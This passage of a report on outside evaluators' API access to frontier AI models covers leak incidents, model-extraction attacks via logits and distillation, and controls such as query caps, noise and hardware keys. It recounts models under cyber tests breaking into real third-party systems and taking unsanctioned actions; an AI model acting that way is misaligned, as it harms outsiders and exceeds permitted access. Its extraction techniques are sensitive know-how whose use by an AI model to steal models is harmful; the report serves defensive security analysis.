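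Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. They drew on research, public incidents and the experts' views, and used citations in the matrix to show how strong the evidence is. The columns for credentials and persistence have no citations, although they present both as amplifying all the other risks. The claim is still plausible because both problems are familiar from ordinary computer security, but nobody has measured them among evaluators.

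The matrix also has some inconsistencies. The study counts six types of access in one place and seven in another, while the matrix has eight rows. The study names queries and evaluation data as the types with the lowest overall risk, but each has a high rating and configuration has none. The row for tools and environment shows no credential risk, although another table lists login tokens under this access and credential compromise among its dangers. The matrix is useful as a checklist, but adding up its ratings to get a score would be a mistake.

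Other work has similar limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* also maps degrees of access to risks, and it too relies on working groups, a survey and interviews. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes telling existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge for the taskforce.

### Leaks through researchers and contractors

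The best-known leak through outside researchers was that of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023. Meta had given the model's weights to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it shared such models partly so that researchers could help evaluate them. Within weeks someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

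Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure. Meta didn't mean to publish the model, but someone uploaded it deliberately, so model theft fits at least as well. The case is strong evidence against handing out weights. It is much weaker evidence against APIs, because a researcher who could only send queries to Meta's servers would have had no file to upload.

A closer parallel to API access came in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and about 40 other organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, using the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Details from a data breach at the AI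 training startup Mercor helped them locate the model.

The story relies on a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story broke.

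This is the closest public example of credential compromise through an evaluator, though the reports don't say that anyone stole the login, and the member may have shared it. Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, the group had access to a model on someone else's servers, and Anthropic could close the account. No report suggests that the weights leaked.

The number of people with a login may matter as much as what each login allows. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model, making a leak almost inevitable. Most of those people were using it to secure their own systems. A few evaluators would have added little to that number, although the leak reportedly came through an evaluation contractor.

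Most of the other cases in the RUSI study come from outside the field of AI evaluation. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens belonging to a chatbot from the company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected the chatbot to their customer databases, so the tokens let the attackers take large amounts of data. The case shows how one trusted supplier can expose its clients. It involved no evaluator and no attack on a leading AI model, and it can't show how often evaluators lose their credentials.

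The study's example of access persistence is even weaker. A contractor for Anthropic left open a folder that listed websites for use in fine-tuning. The folder's settings were wrong, but there was no sign of misuse, and nobody kept using an account past its end date. The study therefore offers no real case of an evaluator's forgotten account causing harm.

### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

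Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model as a risk, but they focus on human attackers and accidents. A few months after they published, models' own actions became the best-documented way that outside tests had caused harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises that involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems.

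Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed attacks on outside organisations by models under test. All three developers named Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026).

In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to make a hacking exercise realistic. It found that models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure was in the limits on what the models could do online, and did not involve anyone attacking or stealing them. OpenAI (2026) reported that nobody had explicitly told the models how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute named as a possible cause.

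Evaluator access contributed to these incidents because the tests used models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Lawfare recounts a similar incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Powerful models without safeguards are dangerous wherever they are tested, and each outside evaluator adds another environment to secure.

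The matrix mainly covers risks to the developer, such as model theft and reconstruction, but these incidents hurt organisations that had no part in the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's systems were breached or its data leaked. A developer that thinks only about protecting its secrets could therefore overlook the main risk to others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide security drive that began in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under stricter rules.

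Time pressure may have contributed to the incidents. Irregular says that such work involves at least thousands of simulations and that evaluators usually have 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run, so a quick check could easily have missed them. Evaluators usually ask for more time to do better science, but more time would also let them check their test environments properly.

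### How few cases there are

There are very few public cases of harm through an evaluator. They are the Mythos Preview intrusion, with no reported damage, and a small group of incidents at Irregular and the UK institute. The LLaMA leak is another if researchers count as evaluators. No evaluator in these cases stole a developer's training methods or extracted a model through an API.

The true number could be higher. The Record noted that Irregular gave no total and used words such as "several" and "a handful". Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out how much searching it took to find these four incidents, and few developers could do the same. Someone who quietly copied a document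 or remembered a training method would leave even less evidence. The evidence supports careful controls, but it gives no basis for estimating how often evaluators cause leaks or treating them as the main threat to a developer's secrets.

### Evaluators who work for several developers

The field is small, so developers often share evaluators. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Irregular, whose website also lists Google as a customer. One mistake in a shared test environment can affect competitors at once. Tests of different companies' models can also affect each other. OpenAI reported that during the UK institute's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's model had left in public view.

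An evaluator who works with several developers can also carry knowledge from one to another. Suppose an evaluator reads one company's internal documents and learns that a certain mix of training data greatly improved its model in one area. Months later, the evaluator advises a competitor whose model is weak in that area, and might reveal the secret unintentionally by asking a pointed question. The matrix has no separate category for this risk. The closest is capability reconstruction, and the study lists insiders and competitors among those who might attempt it.

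An API can keep weights on the developer's servers, but it gives limited protection against evaluators passing on what they learn. This risk is modest for evaluators who only send prompts, and grows with access to training details and internal reports. It also grows when evaluators work inside the company, where they may hear about plans unrelated to their tests. The incidents at Irregular are not evidence of such leaks, because they exposed a flaw in shared equipment but no developer's secrets.

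Giving each developer its own evaluator would reduce the risk, but an evaluator with one client would depend on that client for its income and would have no other models for comparison. Much of an experienced evaluator's value comes from having seen how other models fail. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators to keep training methods confidential while letting them reuse what they have learned about testing, but the two are sometimes hard to separate. If an evaluator discovers that one company's training method caused its model to deceive, the finding is a trade secret, but it is also a good reason to check other companies' models for the same problem.

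### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

A successful dangerous-capability test may produce information that the developer wants to keep from the public. An evaluator that tests a helpful-only model on biology could end up storing hazardous answers on its own computers. A safeguard test produces a record of which protections failed. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation data and results a high rating for accidental exposure. They add that even a developer's threat model, which describes the attacks the developer expects, can help an attacker choose a target.

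Such findings are easier to leak than weights. A leading model's weights fill a very large file, while the most harmful part of a test report may fit on one page, so limits on outgoing data that would stop someone from copying the weights could let that page through. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard within days or weeks of hearing about it, which makes a leaked finding about it less useful, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they have spread.

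Outsiders need some detail to judge whether a test was sound, so evaluators can't keep everything secret. They can publish the score and the general method, and give the hazardous transcripts only to the developer and, where necessary, to a government body. Readers then have to trust part of the result without seeing the evidence for it.

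## How much of a model can be reconstructed from what an API returns?

The weights stay on the developer's servers, but every reply depends on them and so carries some information about the model. Logits can expose exact facts about its structure. A competitor can use ordinary text to train another model with similar skills, although the text doesn't expose those facts.

### The geometry of logits

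Before a language model chooses a token, it has reduced the text so far to a hidden vector, h, which is a list of d numbers. It multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

The number d is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The hidden vector changes with the prompt, but W stays the same. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so all the lists lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

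A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows the effect. The last three columns give its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (1, 3) | h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| E | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the first prompt, C's logit is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The third prompt's logits equal twice the first prompt's logits minus the second's. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because its hidden vector has only two numbers. A stack of 1,000 outputs would still have rank two, meaning it contains only two independent lists. Someone who could see the logits, but not W or h, could work out the width by finding this rank.

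That person would also notice that C always equals A + B, that D equals A − B, and that E equals 2A + B. These rules describe the last layer completely except for the choice of coordinates. For any invertible two-by-two matrix G, the pair WG and G⁻¹h produces the same logits as W and h, so logits can reveal W only up to a linear transformation.

Log-probabilities reveal the same structure, because each one equals the token's logit minus a constant shared by the whole reply. Subtracting the reply's average log-probability removes that constant. Tiny numerical errors make every output look slightly independent of the others, so researchers compute singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and look for a sharp drop after the first d.

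### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tested this idea on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. By combining the two features, the researchers could work out the full list of logits.

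| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

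OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models.

This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed language model of this kind, but the attack recovered only a small part of each model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, whose non-linear steps break the simple geometry the attack relies on. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. A model's width is mainly useful as a clue to its overall size.

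*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. From this they suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, an estimate much less certain than the width because it assumes that the model has the usual proportions. They thought the leak did more good than harm, because outsiders could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

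OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries that the attack needed. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of commercial AI services, concludes that an interface's design directly determines how well it keeps a model confidential.

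Such restrictions can also hinder evaluators. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for text customers supplied. Evaluators need these to score rare replies, but OpenAI withdrew the option in 2023, before this research. A separate evaluation API could restore it for a few approved users.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) examines how log-probabilities can also help an outsider reconstruct a hidden prompt. This risk matters less with evaluators, who should receive the system prompt anyway.

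### Beyond the last layer

Newer theory suggests that full logits could reveal more than one layer. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the geometry from single tokens to whole continuations, using a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every possible continuation. The paper proves that an algorithm with access to full logits can efficiently learn to imitate the model if a table of much lower rank approximates this one well enough.

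An imitation built with a simplified version of the method, from a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produced readable but clumsy text, such as a story about a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". Larger models may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The proof requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank rises, but on a 1-billion-parameter model the error fell only as the rank to the power of −0.1. At that rate, halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem is a reason for caution about unlimited access to logits, but it doesn't provide a practical way to copy a leading model.

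Text may be more useful than logits for copying a model's skills. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used different outputs from this "teacher" to train a "student" from the same base model. The student gained 12% of the teacher's improvement when trained on scores for only the most likely tokens, 56% when trained on full logits, and 96% when trained on the teacher's written solutions.

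With full logits, the student matched the teacher's next-token predictions almost perfectly on the test measure but still missed nearly half of the skill. This is probably because those logits covered given pieces of text, while the written solutions showed how the teacher worked through a problem from start to finish. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a real competitor would not start from the same base model, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment gives developers little reason to think a model is safe just because its API returns only text.

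### Distillation from ordinary text

Distillation trains a new model using only another model's replies to ordinary prompts, so it needs no special access. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service generally forbid competitors from distilling those models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published a second report in September, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives that report's main figures.

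| Company accused | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
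| Zhipu | September | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

OpenAI made similar accusations about DeepSeek when it wrote to a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempt peaked at 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated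 with Moonshot.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI date the first of these campaigns to late 2024. They say that DeepSeek used replies from American models to train its own throughout the first half of 2025.

These figures come from the accusers, who have commercial reasons to make the accusations. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation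 a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to its use without permission.

The counts also don't show how much the copiers gained. OpenAI said the extraction attempts in July were "not necessarily successful".

Several campaigns tried to obtain the chain of thought, which most commercial services hide or summarise. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much this reasoning helps someone copy a model. OpenAI trained one student model on a model's exact reasoning and another on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first student usually did better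 after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead when it could use the most computing power tested but fell behind with less.

Raw reasoning therefore seems to give some advantage to someone copying a model, but less consistently than developers' concern might suggest. Evaluators need that reasoning to look for deception. Developers can reasonably withhold it from the public, but this experiment is a weak argument for withholding it from a few identified evaluators.

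### Evaluators' queries compared with copiers'

Evaluations have no standard number of queries, but the required sample size gives a rough idea. Measuring a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 replies. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would cover almost 1,700 such measurements. Testing for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies takes 30,000 replies, and the Alibaba campaign was about 5,000 times that size.

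But some evaluations are much larger. Measuring the frequency of that rare behaviour precisely would take about a million replies, several times the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. Tests of agents can also involve many exchanges. If each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken 100 exchanges, the total would have been about 14 million, close to the number in the February report.

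The number of replies is therefore a poor way to tell evaluators from copiers, and the content of the replies matters more. A million answers to the same question about deception would do little to train another model, while far fewer transcripts of skilled programming could be valuable. Anthropic said the campaigns it found in February targeted reasoning, programming and tool use. Evaluators who test dangerous capabilities collect the same kind of transcripts.

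As with jailbreaks, giving evaluators access adds to the risk mainly when they test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, because copiers can't otherwise get replies from those models. Developers also have to check who the evaluators are. Anthropic named security research programmes among the routes copiers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

### What each kind of output could reveal

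| Output | What it could reveal | Main use for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's skills, through distillation | Tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| Raw chain of thought | The same skills, sometimes more effectively | Signs of deception or evaluation awareness |
| Top log-probabilities | Little structure alone, but much more if the user can also change the scores | Multiple-choice tests |
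| Full logits | The width and most of the last layer, and in theory more | The probability of a rare reply |
| Activations | The weights of steps whose inputs and outputs are both visible | Probes and other studies of internals |
| Gradients | In some cases, the weights themselves | Searching for inputs that cause failures |

The toy model shows why activations reveal more than logits. Suppose an evaluator can see the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) and A's corresponding logits, 2 and 1. If A's row of W is (a, b), then 2a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the exact row and removes the uncertainty about coordinates.

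The same reasoning applies to linear steps deeper in the model. Returning full activations could therefore remove the obstacle that prevented Carlini and colleagues from getting past the last layer, although none of these studies tested this on a large model. A developer can avoid most of the problem by running the analysis itself and returning only the result, such as a probe's score.

Some gradients reveal weights even more directly. The gradient of C's logit with respect to the hidden vector is (1, 1), which is C's row of W, so a single reply would reveal that row. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which gradients were enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly, but they add that existing methods for copying whole networks don't scale to commercial language models. An evaluator searching for harmful inputs usually needs gradients only with respect to the prompt,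 and the developer could use those gradients on its own servers without returning them.

### What the defences cost an evaluator

Rounding, truncation and noise protect a model's structure by making its numerical outputs less exact, but they do little to prevent distillation from text. Each also makes some tests less accurate, and how much depends on what the evaluator is measuring.

Rounding does little harm to evaluators' measurements if the developer rounds log-probabilities rather than probabilities. With two decimal places, each log-probability is off by at most 0.005, which changes a token's probability by about 0.5%. The errors partly cancel over a longer reply, so the probability of a 100-token text would typically be off by about 3%. With one decimal place, the typical error is about 30%. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places would turn a chance of 0.4% into zero, which would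 make many rare replies look impossible.

But mild rounding probably offers little protection. Boyle and colleagues explain that small errors leave the drop in the singular values visible. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues could still find a LLaMA model's width when they stored its weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16.

**Truncation** means returning scores for only the most likely tokens. *Beyond Indistinguishability*, a 2026 study of extraction risk, puts the usual maximum at 20. In the small mathematics model that Nie and colleagues tested, the top 20 tokens left out 17.6% of the probability on average. A multiple-choice test loses almost nothing as long as all the answer letters appear in the list. Scoring a fixed text is harder because one missing token prevents an exact result. The evaluator then knows only that the missing token was no more likely than the last one listed.

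It would be better to let evaluators choose which tokens to score, with a limit on the number per prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that their attack needs at least as many scores for each prompt as the model's width, so a limit below that width would block it. They thought this impractical for a public API, because the provider would have to track everyone's queries and an attacker could open several accounts. These problems are much smaller with a few known evaluators. The limit must not depend on the model's true width, or it would reveal that width.

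**Noise** creates a more direct conflict. If the API adds fresh random errors to each reply, an attacker can repeat the query and average the errors out. In experiments by Boyle and colleagues, this defence began to fail after about 40 repetitions. An evaluator can do the same, but needs many more queries.

Boyle and colleagues therefore propose noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key. Repeating a prompt gives the same error, so neither an attacker nor an evaluator can remove it by averaging the results. If the noise changed each token's log-probability by about 0.1, independently of the other tokens, the total for a 100-token text would typically be off by about 1, and the text's probability by a factor of about 2.7. Averages over many different prompts would be less affected.

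The version that worked best in tests also changes the gaps between logits before adding the noise. It largely preserves text quality, but the reported probabilities may still be inaccurate. The noise also affects which tokens the model chooses, so if the public version doesn't have the same noise, the evaluator is testing a slightly different model.

Carlini and colleagues describe a gentler option: disguising the model's width. They added false dimensions to a small model so that its width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. The added values were small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions, so an evaluator would lose almost nothing.

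Query limits slow both kinds of copying, but they also restrict what an evaluator can rule out. An evaluator needs about 15,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 5,000, so a cap of 10,000 would be too low. Finding the width of OpenAI's ada took up to 2 million queries. A cap of a few hundred thousand would have stopped that attack but still allowed a campaign as large as the one Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek.

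The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This may be the most troublesome defence for evaluators because they can't see it. Anthropic lists high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as typical signs of distillation, and many evaluations have all three. If an automated system wrongly flagged an evaluator as copying the model, the evaluator could unknowingly publish results based on altered responses. Developers that use this defence should exempt evaluators' accounts and confirm the exemption in writing.

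## Which controls can an evaluation API apply?

Through an evaluation API, a developer can control who takes part in a test, which version of the model they can access, how many requests they send and what happens to the results. Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security, where companies use them to manage auditors and contractors, but some make the test less accurate.

### Who is responsible for each control

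Hurel and colleagues list controls for most of their risk categories and mark each group of controls as either the developer's responsibility or a joint responsibility. This section describes the main controls in the order they apply in an evaluation.

| Stage | Control | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Secrecy clauses, a ban on collecting outputs for distillation, protection for good-faith research | Both |
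| Vetting | Security assessment of the evaluator, staff screening and training | Both |
| Login | Several proofs of identity, hardware keys, the fewest rights that the task requires | Developer |
| Testing | Endpoints limited to the task, isolated fine-tuning, environments that block exports | Developer |
| Testing | Approval of access on a need-to-know basis, review of query patterns | Developer |
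| Testing | Session logs, secure storage of transcripts | Both |
| Findings | A deadline for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities | Both |
| Closure | Automatic expiry of logins | Developer |
| Closure | Deletion of data, checks for forgotten accounts | Both |

The developer runs the servers, so it is responsible for all the technical controls. The evaluator is not solely responsible for any control, although only it can secure its own computers. A contract should name one party for each shared duty, because otherwise each may assume that the other is doing it. A named person should check for mistakes such as the internet connection left open in the hacking exercises at Irregular.

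The list has no entry for model manipulation, even though the ability to change a model's internals received the largest number of high ratings in the taskforce's matrix. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues list under jailbreaks.

### Agreement and vetting

Evaluation contracts are rarely public, but developers publish similar terms for customers who want less restricted models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for life-science organisations. Applicants confirm on the form that they regularly review staff access and have a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers may use the models only for the purposes in their approved application, and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours.

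Those terms would suit an evaluation, but others would not. OpenAI may suspend access whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services "or its business", and it can change the terms by posting an update. An evaluator under such terms could lose access because its early results were embarrassing. An evaluation contract needs fixed terms and a short list of security grounds for suspension. It should also state who pays if the model attacks an outside system during an authorised test.

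The next control is vetting. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps for joining Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security teams models that refuse fewer hacking requests. Daybreak serves defenders rather than evaluators, but its public instructions describe many of these controls in detail. Persona, an identity-checking company, first verifies the business. OpenAI then decides which models the applicant may use and through which account.

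Vetting also lets a developer choose its own evaluators. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) mapped the access schemes of six developers. They found that control over these schemes let companies favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They proposed that an independent body assess applications.

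Harrington and Vermeulen also describe a proposal by Longpre and colleagues to give several trusted organisations their own API keys. Each could share its key with researchers it knows and would be responsible for any misuse. The developer would have fewer people to vet, but more people would hold working logins, which was a weakness in the Mythos Preview case. If each trusted organisation instead issued a separate key to each researcher, the developer would keep most of the benefit and could cut off one person at a time.

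### Accounts and keys

If each person has a named account, the developer can trace a problem to one person and close that login without stopping the whole evaluation. A hardware key makes the login harder to share. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI would require individual members of its cybersecurity programme to use such keys from 1 September 2026. Members without one would return to standard access.

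The secret in a hardware key stays inside a physical device, so nobody can post it on a forum the way they could post a password. Such a key might have hindered the group that used a contractor's login to reach Mythos Preview. But it can't stop an authorised person from running requests for friends.

Automated tests use API keys, which are strings of text that are easy to copy. OpenAI ties each key to one project within an organisation's account. By default, its specialised cybersecurity model GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief would need access to the customer's network as well as the key. These controls interfere little with testing, although an evaluator that rents cloud computers for large runs has to arrange fixed addresses.

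### Limited endpoints and hidden abilities

An endpoint is an address that accepts a particular kind of request. Hurel and colleagues recommend endpoints tailored to the agreed task. For the test of software flaws, an endpoint might offer one model, its chain of thought and tools for running code, but no fine-tuning.

Evaluators can't always predict which functions they will need. For example, if the model's scores looked suspiciously low, the evaluator would want to fine-tune it to check for sandbagging. The contract could list such extra functions and the results that would justify switching them on, so that the parties wouldn't have to negotiate again in the middle of the test.

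Using models with fewer safeguards usually requires separate permission. OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for everyday defensive work and Red for advanced, authorised security testing. Approval for Blue doesn't include Red, and Red customers initially need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Even then, an administrator must enable the reduced refusals for a particular project or group of users. With some models, users must also ask for them in each request.

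These steps prevent an organisation from using a less restricted model by accident, but they can also lead an evaluator to test the wrong set-up. If a request to the model GPT-6.1 Terra omits the Daybreak setting, the standard safeguards apply. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, whatever settings the customer switches on. An evaluator who overlooked either rule could mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability.

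OpenAI suggests that customers check their set-up before work begins by asking the model to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw, for use only on a local test system. If the model refuses, the set-up may be wrong, or company policy may block the request even though the set-up is correct. The customer can't tell which from the refusal alone.

An evaluation API should therefore report, with every reply, which safeguards were active and whether any intervened. The classifier responses in Charnock and colleagues' access level AL2 would provide part of this information. To test the model's full ability, evaluators still need a helpful-only version with the classifiers off. Daybreak doesn't offer one, because some safeguards remain even in Red.

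### Query limits

A cap that slows copying also limits how many replies an evaluator can collect. With a cap of 5,000 replies a day, an evaluator could collect 25,000 in five days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in about 8,300 replies. In 20 days it could collect 100,000, enough for the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in about 33,000. A low cap and a short deadline together can leave an evaluator with almost no chance of seeing rare failures.

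The developer and evaluator can work out a cap on samples from the test plan. They add up the samples each test needs, allow a margin for failed runs, and agree on a total that the evaluator can use at any pace. A total also limits how many samples a forgotten account could collect, which a daily cap with no end date does not.

Money can also limit the number of samples. A grant of $1,000 spread over 30,000 replies leaves about 3 cents each. That may be enough for short answers, but probably not for a hacking exercise that runs for hundreds of steps.

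### Logs and prior approval

Logs let a developer notice a stolen login or an attempt at distillation. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what operations they carried out. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers also review the pattern of queries.

Logs that include prompts expose the evaluator's private questions. The API can instead record only the account, time, endpoint and volume of data. Such a log would still reveal a login from an unusual location or a sudden rise in traffic. It would be less useful for detecting distillation, since the content of replies matters more than their number.

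Some developers offer not to store customers' text. OpenAI calls this Zero Data Retention, and Daybreak customers must arrange it separately for the exact account they will use. Projects that use it with GPT-6 Cyber generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Without special hardware, the evaluator has to trust that the developer isn't storing the text.

Prior approval reveals even more to the developer than logs do, because the developer learns about each request before answering it. If an evaluator needs permission for every new document or function, a request for examples of training on deception reveals the suspicion behind it. Waiting for approval also slows the evaluation. If each approval takes one working day and an investigation needs 30 requests in sequence, the approvals alone take 30 working days, more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues suggest as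 a minimum for a whole evaluation.

Approving the scope once, at the start, would avoid most of this. The evaluator could then use anything within the scope without asking, and the developer could check the audit trail afterwards. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest a similar arrangement for long-term monitoring, in which particular researchers keep their access without submitting a new proposal for each project. Need-to-know approval makes more sense for the most sensitive material, such as training recipes, where one careless disclosure could give away years of the developer's work.

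### Account bans

A safety researcher who tries to jailbreak a model looks much like an attacker. Harrington and Vermeulen, drawing on Longpre and colleagues, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney closed several paid accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image generator copied protected works, and gave no refund. Such suspensions appeared to be fairly rare, but the possibility of one can discourage people from testing.

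The rules have changed little since then. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) warns researchers that the company acts when an organisation's prompts break its usage policy too often, and a test of safeguards would exceed almost any limit on violations.

Anthropic offers two ways around this. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and Anthropic will then label the researchers' accounts. Others can apply to a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks. The exemption solves the technical problem, but it favours researchers with contacts at the company over the most independent ones.

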